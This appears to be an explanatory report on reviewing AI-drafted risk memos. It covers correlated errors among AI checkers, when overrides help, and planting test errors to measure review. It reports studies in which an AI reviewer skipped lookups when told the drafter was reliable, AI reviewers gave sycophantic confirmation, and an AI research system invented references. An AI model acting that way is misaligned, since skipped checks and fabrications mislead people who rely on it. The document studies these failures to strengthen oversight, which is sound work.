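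In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs passed with a wrong figure. Measured in the instructions' units, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo gave the same 3% figure but added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing. Errors got through in 17.5% of the 40 briefs.

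All 16 missed errors got through because the reviewer hadn't looked at a line that would have exposed them. A company should therefore be careful about the track record it gives a reviewer. An accurate record is useful, but a vendor's figure from easier documents could do more harm than no figure.

The results fit the formula less well in other respects. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either every line or none, rather than checking gradually more. The test also couldn't show whether the escape rate stays the same when the drafter improves. Nine lookups were enough to cover every line, so no errors escaped when the reviewer checked everything.

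### What the model leaves out

Lijo's experiment had no human participants, so 68 minutes is not a measured optimum for a risk officer. People get tired, and few risk officers are told exactly what an error would cost, as the reviewer in the experiment was.

The model also assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, while the supplier memo had five faults. It assumes, too, that reviewers read the whole draft. Lijo calculates that if they stop at the first error they find, a better drafting system lets slightly more errors through. The formula for the best review time also fails if errors turn up in a different pattern from the one assumed. But in 12 comparisons with other patterns, the over-trusting reviewer was never slower and never let fewer errors through, so that part of the argument is more reliable than the exact review times.

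The model's most serious limitation is that it assumes reviewers can find every error if they look long enough. Following the supplier memo's advice, for example, would have cost the company roughly €3 million more than adding a second supplier. At €100 per working hour, that is 30,000 hours, or 300 times the damage assumed for the board memo. With the other inputs unchanged, the best checking time rises only to about three hours, and according to the formula, just one draft in 90,000 would still get through with an error.

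The best reason to add a second reviewer is that they may know something the first doesn't, and so catch errors that the first would almost never catch with more time. Someone who has never heard of the board's 70% limit on a single supplier will not find the breach by reading the memo for a fourth hour, but a person who knows about the limit might see it in five minutes.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

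Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of errors. This is far worse than the model's reviewer, but plausible for people who work partly outside their field. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both of them (0.4 × 0.4). Out of every 100 errors, the second reviewer therefore catches 24 that the first missed.

Independence means that knowing the first reviewer missed an error tells you nothing about whether the second will. This is rarely true, because some errors are hard for everyone. A correlation measures how far the misses go together, from 0 for independent misses to 1 when the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed. If both miss a share m of errors and the correlation is r, the share that gets past both is

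m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m at 40% and r at 0.5, this is 16% + 12% = 28%. The result is the same as if the second reviewer copied the first one's answer half the time and worked independently the other half.

The value of the second review depends on the same inputs as before. For the board memo, it is the 10% error rate, times the extra share of errors caught, times the 5,940 minutes saved per error.

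| Correlation of misses | Errors that get past both | Extra errors caught by the second reviewer | Value per board memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24% | 143 minutes |
| 0.3 | 23% | 17% | 100 minutes |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% | 71 minutes |
| 0.8 | 35% | 5% | 29 minutes |
| 1 | 40% | None | None |

A second review that takes an hour clearly pays for itself if the two reviewers are independent, barely does so at a correlation of 0.5, and loses money at 0.8. A company with a second reviewer available should therefore consider how correlated the two reviewers are before adding the second. A second risk analyst with the same training and documents might add less than a buyer who reviews less carefully but has visited the supplier.

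The company can't calculate the correlation from reviews in which nobody knows the right answer, but it can estimate it from errors planted to test whether the review works.

### Colleagues who read the first opinion

The correlation between the two reviews rises most easily when the second reviewer receives the draft with the first reviewer's comments attached, which encourages the second to rely on them. If the second reviewer signs whenever the first has signed, the correlation is 1, and the company pays for a second review that catches no further errors.

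Song describes a similar effect in an earlier pilot with AI reviewers. Reviewers in the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and produced only "sycophantic confirmation". Song gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it matches the anchoring one would expect in people.

Two reviewers should write separate lists of findings before they compare notes. Discussion can still help after that, since the executives whose forecasts improved after a discussion had each made a private forecast first. If the two lists hardly overlap, both reviewers probably missed a good deal, and the memo may need a third review. If the lists match closely, either the reviewers found nearly everything or they have the same blind spots, and the company can't tell which from the lists alone.

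### AI checkers and shared errors

A second AI system is a much cheaper second reviewer. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November, from a survey by the research company GWI, that business leaders in the UK are already using one AI system to check the facts in another's output. Of the leaders surveyed, 81% used AI every day, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. The 56% shows that there are plenty of errors for a checker to catch. It doesn't show that checking AI with AI fails, because it doesn't separate the decisions that a second system checked from those that nobody checked.

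A second model is less likely to catch the first model's error if the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore give a company a less independent check than it expects.

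The same study used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of adding AI judges. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair of sentences was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation r, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, which for nine judges is 9/4.1, or about 2.2. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between an Anthropic and a Google model, so using models from different developers did not guarantee independent errors.

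Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Approval of the supplier memo by three AI checkers is therefore weaker evidence than three independent approvals would be. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes on the same kind of task, but this estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable. Some of the sentences were also ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the majority may have had a defensible reading.

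The model that wrote the draft is the worst choice to check it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, each model also accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh session and when it wasn't told which model had written them.

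There is also evidence that the best models differ more than this suggests. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether the work of AI agents met written criteria. On average, the errors of two models overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. This is encouraging, but the models could still tend to fail together. If two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 5% of all their errors will be shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model, one built for such decisions.

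Song's experiment with planted errors is closer to the reviewer's task. A fresh session of the model that wrote the texts missed 94 of 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both models missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, which is low enough for the second model to be useful, though each model missed more than half of the errors.

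### The case for automated critics

Some researchers want companies to rely more on AI checkers. According to Walsh, the team that studied how GPT-4 defended its answers against BCG consultants recommends "judge agents", LLM-based systems whose only task is to criticise other AI output. They would run continuously alongside the drafting system, whereas a person questions it only occasionally. A judge agent also has no conversation with the drafting system in which it could be persuaded to accept an answer. However, the study didn't test judge agents, and the evidence on shared errors is a reason to doubt that they can replace a person.

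The better argument for AI reviewers is that they are cheap and find things people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers were correct, important and well supported. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and some from AI systems. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Of the AI systems' criticisms, 26% were points that no human reviewer had raised.

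But the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The set-up may explain part of this gap, since the AI systems could make at most five points each and probably all chose the most obvious ones. Journals also pick reviewers with different specialities. A company can do the same with its human reviewers, for example by including someone who has spent ten years in purchasing, but AI models don't have that kind of work experience.

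Combining several AI systems helps more than the correlations might suggest. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, and all eleven systems and settings together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of planted errors, and several models combined caught 83.3%.

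But someone has to read all the comments. The eleven reviews in Litvak's test contained more than 3,600 comments, or about 360 per paper before removing duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. A risk officer who receives 360 comments on a memo will go back to skimming, so one or two good checkers with a short list of serious objections are probably more useful than eleven.

In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. One deleted item was a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader should ask what they left out. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found the same weakness in AI reviews of instruction files for AI agents. There, 24.6% of the human reviewers' comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of the AI reviewers'. At a large AI conference that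 gave authors an AI review alongside the human ones, people preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. But *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed.

This suggests splitting the review of a risk memo between an AI checker and a human. The AI checker, which should come from a different developer than the drafting model, can look for wrong figures, contradictions and sources that don't support the text. The human reviewer should write their own list of problems before seeing the AI's, and should spend most of their time on missing options, the company's aim and facts that aren't in any document.

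The AI check won't necessarily shorten the human review. Suppose it removes half of the errors in the board memo, so that q falls from 10% to 5%. If the remaining errors are no harder to find, the best checking time drops from 68 minutes to 54. But an AI checker is likely to remove the errors that are easy to find. If the rest take an average of 40 minutes to find instead of 20, the best checking time rises to 80 minutes, and a reviewer who relaxes because the AI has already checked the memo will spend less time on it when more is needed.

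## Deciding whether to accept, amend or reject

After checking the recommendation, the approver can accept, amend or reject it. Amending and rejecting are both overrides, and an override can do harm because some overridden recommendations were right.

### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 recommendations, of which 10 are faulty. The table compares three reviewers whose advice the approver always follows. The figures are invented and assume that changing a faulty recommendation corrects it and changing a sound one makes it faulty.

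| Reviewer's habit | Faulty ones put right | Sound ones spoiled | Faulty after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Changes whatever looks wrong | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Changes only what they can show to be wrong | 4 | 1 | 7 |

The reviewer who changes whatever looks wrong catches 50% of faulty recommendations but also spoils 10% of sound ones. Because there are nine times as many sound recommendations as faulty ones, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. With a worse system that got 40 out of 100 recommendations wrong, the same reviewer would correct 20 and spoil only 6. This reviewer breaks even when about one in six recommendations is wrong, so a habit that was useful with an old system can become harmful after an upgrade.

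The most successful reviewer in the table overrides a recommendation only when they know something relevant that the system didn't have, or when they have found a specific fault, such as the 18% in the supplier memo being based on last year's accounts. A feeling that 18% is too high meets neither condition, but it is a good reason to ask for the source, since asking takes an hour at most and leaves a sound recommendation intact.

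A reviewer who only counts errors treats them as equally expensive, but they rarely are. If the system recommends dropping the company's flood insurance, wrongly rejecting the advice costs €120,000 a year, while wrongly accepting it could cost €30 million. Even modest doubt about the recommendation is therefore enough reason to reject it.

### What managers' changes did to sales forecasts

The longest record of overrides comes from sales forecasting, where software produces a figure, a manager may change it, and actual sales later show which was closer. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) draws on over 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies' staff changed 75% of the software's forecasts. At three of the companies, the changes reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. The fourth, a retailer, was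 found to be forecasting something other than sales.

Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did slight harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take nerve, so people usually make them only when they have good information. Many of the small changes looked like attempts to show that somebody had done some work. In a risk memo, changing 18% to 17% is equally pointless unless that one percentage point would change the decision.

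Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes at the three companies went in the wrong direction. For example, the software might forecast 600 units, a manager raise this to 650, and the company sell 580. If the managers had made only their downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. The most likely reason is optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

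An optimistic change to a risk memo usually makes a loss look smaller or a favoured plan look cheaper, so it should need stronger evidence than a pessimistic one. The reviewer of the supplier memo made an optimistic change by replacing the 18% with 6%, and the buyer then objected and showed that 6% was too low.

The software in that study used simple statistics, but later research also found weak results from human changes. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. People showed little sign of using relevant information that the software lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Information that the system lacks therefore justifies a change only if it helps predict the outcome. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal,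 in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, point out that much of what other departments tell forecasters has no predictive value, or none that anyone has established.

Results with more advanced tools are mixed. At a car-parts retailer, managers' overrides made a data-driven tool's decisions significantly less profitable, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people complemented a retailer's machine-learning forecasts best when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low. People were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high, because there is a lot of random movement to react to in those conditions.

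Reviewers also have less and less information that the system lacks. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an LLM agent that takes over the planner's job of revising statistical forecasts using contextual evidence, such as promotions. Before adjusting a forecast for next month's promotion, reviewers should check whether the system has already accounted for it, or they may count it twice.

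### People and AI systems compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

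The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

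Most of those experiments used older AI systems that predict or classify, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers have since built a version of the analysis that covers only generative AI and is updated automatically by AI agents. In the October 2026 results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*), people and AI together again did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, this time by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced that gap to 0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models in it are probably well behind the current ones.

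The comparison is a little unfair to human review. The researchers know which of the two did better, whereas a company has to choose in advance. Picking the higher of two scores also favours whichever was lucky, and average accuracy doesn't capture the value of preventing one ruinous decision. Still, it is hard to argue from this evidence that adding a person makes a strong system more accurate by default.

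People and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task than when they didn't divide it. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason to ask which parts of a memo a person should decide.

### Approval points in AI-assisted research

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human approval points in a longer task. They ran an AI research system 280 times on four large datasets, mostly about health and ageing in China and Britain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a question, chose a method and drafted a paper.

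In 100 of the runs, the LLM also wrote the code for the data and the statistics, and nobody intervened. In another 100, fixed code did the calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication. Three experts, who didn't know which setup had produced the work, found critical failures in 72% of the runs without these constraints and 16% of those with them. Fabrications, such as invented references, were the main failure in 21 of the unconstrained runs and 3 of the constrained ones.

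Human approval alone does not account for the fall from 72% to 16%, because the fixed code changed at the same time. The remaining 80 runs used two of the datasets to separate the two effects.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for calculations | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the LLM | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Human approval and fixed code each reduced failures in both rows. But each cell contains only 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

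How failures are counted matters more for a business. A run counted as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, because the flaw went no further. This explains how 35% of the constrained runs could fall short of the standard for showing cause and effect while only 16% counted as failures. It also means a reviewer who refused everything would have had a failure rate of 0%. The failure rate measures errors removed, but a company also needs to know how much sound work its reviewers block.

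Rejection also has milder consequences in research than in corporate risk management. An unpublished paper changes nothing, but a company that rejects a plan to replace a failing supplier still has the failing supplier. The approver has to compare the plan with what would happen without it, rather than with a perfect plan.

The timing of the approvals transfers better to companies. The person had to approve the question and the method before seeing the final results, so they couldn't favour a method because they liked its answer. A company can do the same by agreeing on the options and how to estimate losses before anyone sees which option comes out best.

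One refusal is also an example of a well-founded override. The system tried to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. A standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect. The early drafts understated this problem, and the person declined to publish.

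Some evidence from a working business suggests that early intervention is better. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba in August 2024, some of whom supervised an AI agent. When the agent met a problem beyond its ability, a human takeover preserved the quality of service. When the customer's frustration triggered the takeover, it helped less, partly because the workers then made less effort. Board memos differ from customer chats, but a plan that an executive has already announced is probably just as hard to rescue.

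### When the system is usually better than the reviewer

If a company finds that its system's estimates are usually better than its reviewers', the case for overrides looks weak. This situation will become more common. Reviewers can't limit their overrides to the system's poor estimates, because they may not recognise them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

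Judges deciding on bail also choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. So some people can improve on a strong system, but seniority alone won't identify them.

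One answer is for the system to supply the facts and estimates while people decide what the company wants, which limits it must respect and how much risk is acceptable. Even a good forecasting record can't establish that a 9% chance of losing €50 million is acceptable. That depends on the company's risk appetite, which the board sets. Reviewers can also do their part well even if they are poor forecasters.

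The objection is that estimates can contain unstated aims. When staff at the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study raised a forecast, they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. Judged as sales forecasts, their upward changes looked terrible, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. If they changed 500 units to 550, the new figure combined a forecast with a decision about how often the shops could run out. Nobody had set that frequency, and other managers could easily have read the 550 as expected sales.

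The same thing can happen in the supplier memo. The estimate depends on whether the supplier "fails" when it goes bankrupt or when it delivers a month late, and on whether the €50 million includes customers who never come back. Neither choice is purely a matter of fact. A recommendation also adds a judgement about what ought to follow, which is how Albright, writing about algorithms in criminal justice, distinguishes it from a prediction.

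Even specialists disagree about how serious an error is. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether each of 50 errors by medical AI systems could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance. In the main study, an LLM rated 50% of the systems' decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the clinicians' standard. A company that has its AI system rate the impact of risks from 1 to 5 is therefore also leaving the system to determine which risks count as serious.

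The objection is right, but it is mostly a reason to draw the line more carefully. People should define "failure", the period and the losses that count before the system estimates anything. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely outcome first, then adjusting for the costs of being too high or too low. A reviewer who wants to be cautious should likewise keep the 9% estimate and add a separate safety margin that the approver can see. Quietly raising the estimate to 13% would reverse the advice, because switching suppliers becomes worthwhile above 12%.

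Reviewers can still challenge the system's estimates under this division. The reviewer of the supplier memo disputed the 18% by having the model rerun on newer accounts, not by substituting a guess. Correcting an input should be the normal way to dispute a figure because it uses both the reviewer's knowledge and the model's skill.

For estimates that a company makes often, reviewers can also average their own figure with the model's. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1990 study of five companies by Blattberg and Hoch, in which combining managers' forecasts with a model's improved accuracy. The managers' forecasts explained about 25% of the variation that the model missed. Averaging limits the damage from a bad hunch while keeping some of the value of a good one, but it works only if reviewers write down their figure before they see the model's.

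### Choosing between the three

An approver should accept a recommendation if the review found no fault that would change the decision, even if they would have written it differently. Amending is appropriate when a fault has a known and limited correction, such as a notice period of 90 days instead of 60. Whoever amends the recommendation has to update every date and cost that depends on the change.

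Rejection is better when a recommendation has the wrong aim, omits an important option or depends on a fact nobody can check. The supplier memo is a case for rejection. Correcting the 18% figure removes its reason for leaving the supplier, and the remaining text has no plan for a second supplier, so amending the memo would take longer than starting again.

### Sending a plan back

A rejected plan usually goes back to the system for another attempt, and the reviewer has to decide how much feedback to give. The clinical study by Chen and colleagues tested this by having AI systems work through hospital and teaching cases step by step, with only the information available at the time. The researchers stopped each case at the system's first serious error, then let the system continue from there with different kinds of feedback.

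The bare rejection told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. The structured correction stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors.

| Result | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the original error at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

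The same correction in ordinary prose worked about as well (72.6%), so the content of a correction matters rather than its form. The comparison slightly favours the structured correction, which contained the answer. More worryingly, the systems still failed to fix over a quarter of the errors after someone had told them what to do. Most of the systems ran on fairly small open models, and the strongest current models may follow corrections better.

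The new problems are harder to explain. The corrections rarely introduced a risk, but claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. Chen and colleagues think the systems kept applying a correction after the patient's situation had changed. The true increase in new problems could be anywhere from 2 to 19 percentage points. Even so, a bare rejection isn't the safer choice, because it left three-quarters of the original errors in place.

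For the supplier memo, a structured correction could look like this:

> The plan relies on last year's accounts. Based on the latest accounts, excluding the one-off sale, the present supplier has a 9% chance of failing, and switching doesn't pay. Plan instead for the present supplier to keep 60% of the volume and a second supplier to take 40%. The contract guarantees the present supplier at least half, and the board allows no supplier more than 70%. Recalculate every figure that depends on these points. If there are newer accounts, use them and tell us.

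The last sentence is there to stop the correction itself from going out of date.

The reviewer then has to read the whole revised plan, not just the corrected passage. In the clinical study, only 39.6% of structured corrections led to a fixed error, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem within two steps. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error but a new unsafe problem followed. A reviewer who checked only whether the error was gone would have approved those too.

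Correcting one part of a business plan can make other parts wrong, because they depend on each other. The revised supplier plan might split the volume correctly but still include an instruction for the legal department to send the termination notice in week two, or a budget for closing an account that the company now needs. Software that highlights the differences between two versions won't catch either mistake, because the lines that should have changed are the same in both.

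Ideally, someone other than the person who wrote the correction should do the second review, since the writer will look for their own points first. If the second version has new serious faults, a person should write the plan, because a third round may well produce another fluent draft with a different mistake while the supplier's contract keeps running.

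## Testing whether the review works

A company can set up a careful review without ever finding out whether it catches faults. Green (2021) makes this criticism of governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms, for example in courts and welfare agencies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and a few demand "meaningful" human involvement. None requires anyone to test, before the algorithm goes into use, whether people can spot its errors.

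According to Green, most research shows that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so policies that require human review can't provide the protection they are meant to. These policies also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and leave junior staff to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

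Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight. In a company, the risk department could run the trial, and the board could decide from the results whether to use the system.

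Imperfect review still catches some errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as one layer of protection among several and judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who stops four of ten faulty drafts is useful. This argument is convincing if the company would have used the system anyway. If it adopted the system only because a person would check the drafts, the six that get through matter more, and the company should compare them with the faults in the memos its analysts used to write.

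Another reply is that review makes someone responsible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) ties effective oversight to moral responsibility and the right intentions. In practice, the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job well. If someone who lacks these signs off on a decision, the company has someone to blame, but the decision is no safer.

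Green's evidence comes mostly from older algorithms that predict things like reoffending, and even there the results vary. At one child welfare agency Green mentions, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A company therefore can't judge its own reviewers from the general evidence, but it can find out how good they are by testing them.

### How to plant errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Someone outside the review has to organise the test and keep the list of errors.

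The organiser should choose errors that would change a decision, and cover every kind of fault the review is meant to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers a starting point for planting errors in documents. It alters a number in one place so that it contradicts another part of the text, strengthens a claim beyond the evidence, or reverses a conclusion or trend. These errors mostly test whether the reviewer notices contradictions within the text. To test whether the reviewer opens the sources, the organiser has to change a figure everywhere in the memo, so that only the source contradicts it.

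For the supplier memo, the organiser could plant four errors:

- a loss of €50 million that becomes €5 million in one sentence
- a notice period that is wrong throughout the memo but right in the contract
- a new supplier that "has confirmed" its capacity, when it has only said that it expects to have enough
- a missing option, such as extra stock, which the organiser has deleted from the draft

The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors from subtle to blatant and found that AI reviewers generally caught more of the blatant ones. Human reviewers probably do too, so a company can greatly raise its catch rate by planting easier errors.

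Badly made errors also inflate the score. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people checked 50 contradictions that an LLM had planted in research papers and found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences. Every AI review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Before the test, a colleague who doesn't know where the errors are should therefore read the altered memo and mark any passage that looks tampered with.

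Planting errors in a live memo is dangerous because any error the reviewer misses could reach the approver. For large decisions, it is safer to use memos that nobody will act on, such as copies of old memos or memos from another part of the company. For small, frequent items such as packaging orders, the organiser can plant errors in the normal queue if the software blocks every altered order until the organiser restores the original.

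Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when or in which drafts. Reviewers would behave more naturally in a secret test the first time, but staff who discover such tests may stop trusting the organiser. The organiser should reveal the planted errors as soon as the reviewer has finished, so that nobody remembers a false figure as true.

Testers remove the planted errors by restoring the untouched original, because someone correcting the altered copy could easily overlook one of several changes. If the draft is live, the reviewer then reads the clean version. The altered copies must also stay out of the folders that the drafting system searches, or the system may quote a planted figure in a later memo.

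### Lessons from airport baggage screening

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for many years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to earlier proposals for testing radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

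In the largest recent analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But the screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing reviewers or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

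Some of the threat images planted in X-ray scans to test baggage screeners look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats.

The airport study also shows that judging an individual takes many tests. Each screener needed about 100 planted threats for roughly 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners rather than chance. As scores rose and became more alike, the number needed to meet the same standard reached 189. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which requires more tests, if a low score has consequences for the person.

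If errors are planted in 3% of board memos, a reviewer who reads one memo a week would see about three altered memos in two years. A company should therefore combine the results of all its reviewers and use them to judge the review process, not to discipline anyone.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has, on its own, raised the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40% in experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

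The main cause is a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target, rather than a loss of ability. They also tend to stop searching sooner. The effect doesn't always appear, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none in a fairly easy task. Reading a memo differs from searching an image, but a reviewer who has seen fifty sound memos in a row has the same reason to expect the next one to be sound.

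A test in which half of the memos have been altered to contain errors will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in daily work. The organiser should mix the altered memos with many unaltered ones, even though this makes the test slower.

Planted errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary images. Adding extra images with a T, and showing the students where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any false alarms. But in another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra images. A company that plants only wrong digits may therefore not help its reviewers find other kinds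 of error.

The benefit of planting errors isn't certain even then. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan. Planted errors are more useful for measuring a review than for replacing a second reviewer.

### Experts and planted errors in EduPanel

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) came closer to a reviewer's work by planting errors in an AI system's judgements. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They first rated the videos alone. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings.

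The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. After the researchers removed doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained. On average, the experts disagreed with 44% of them and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

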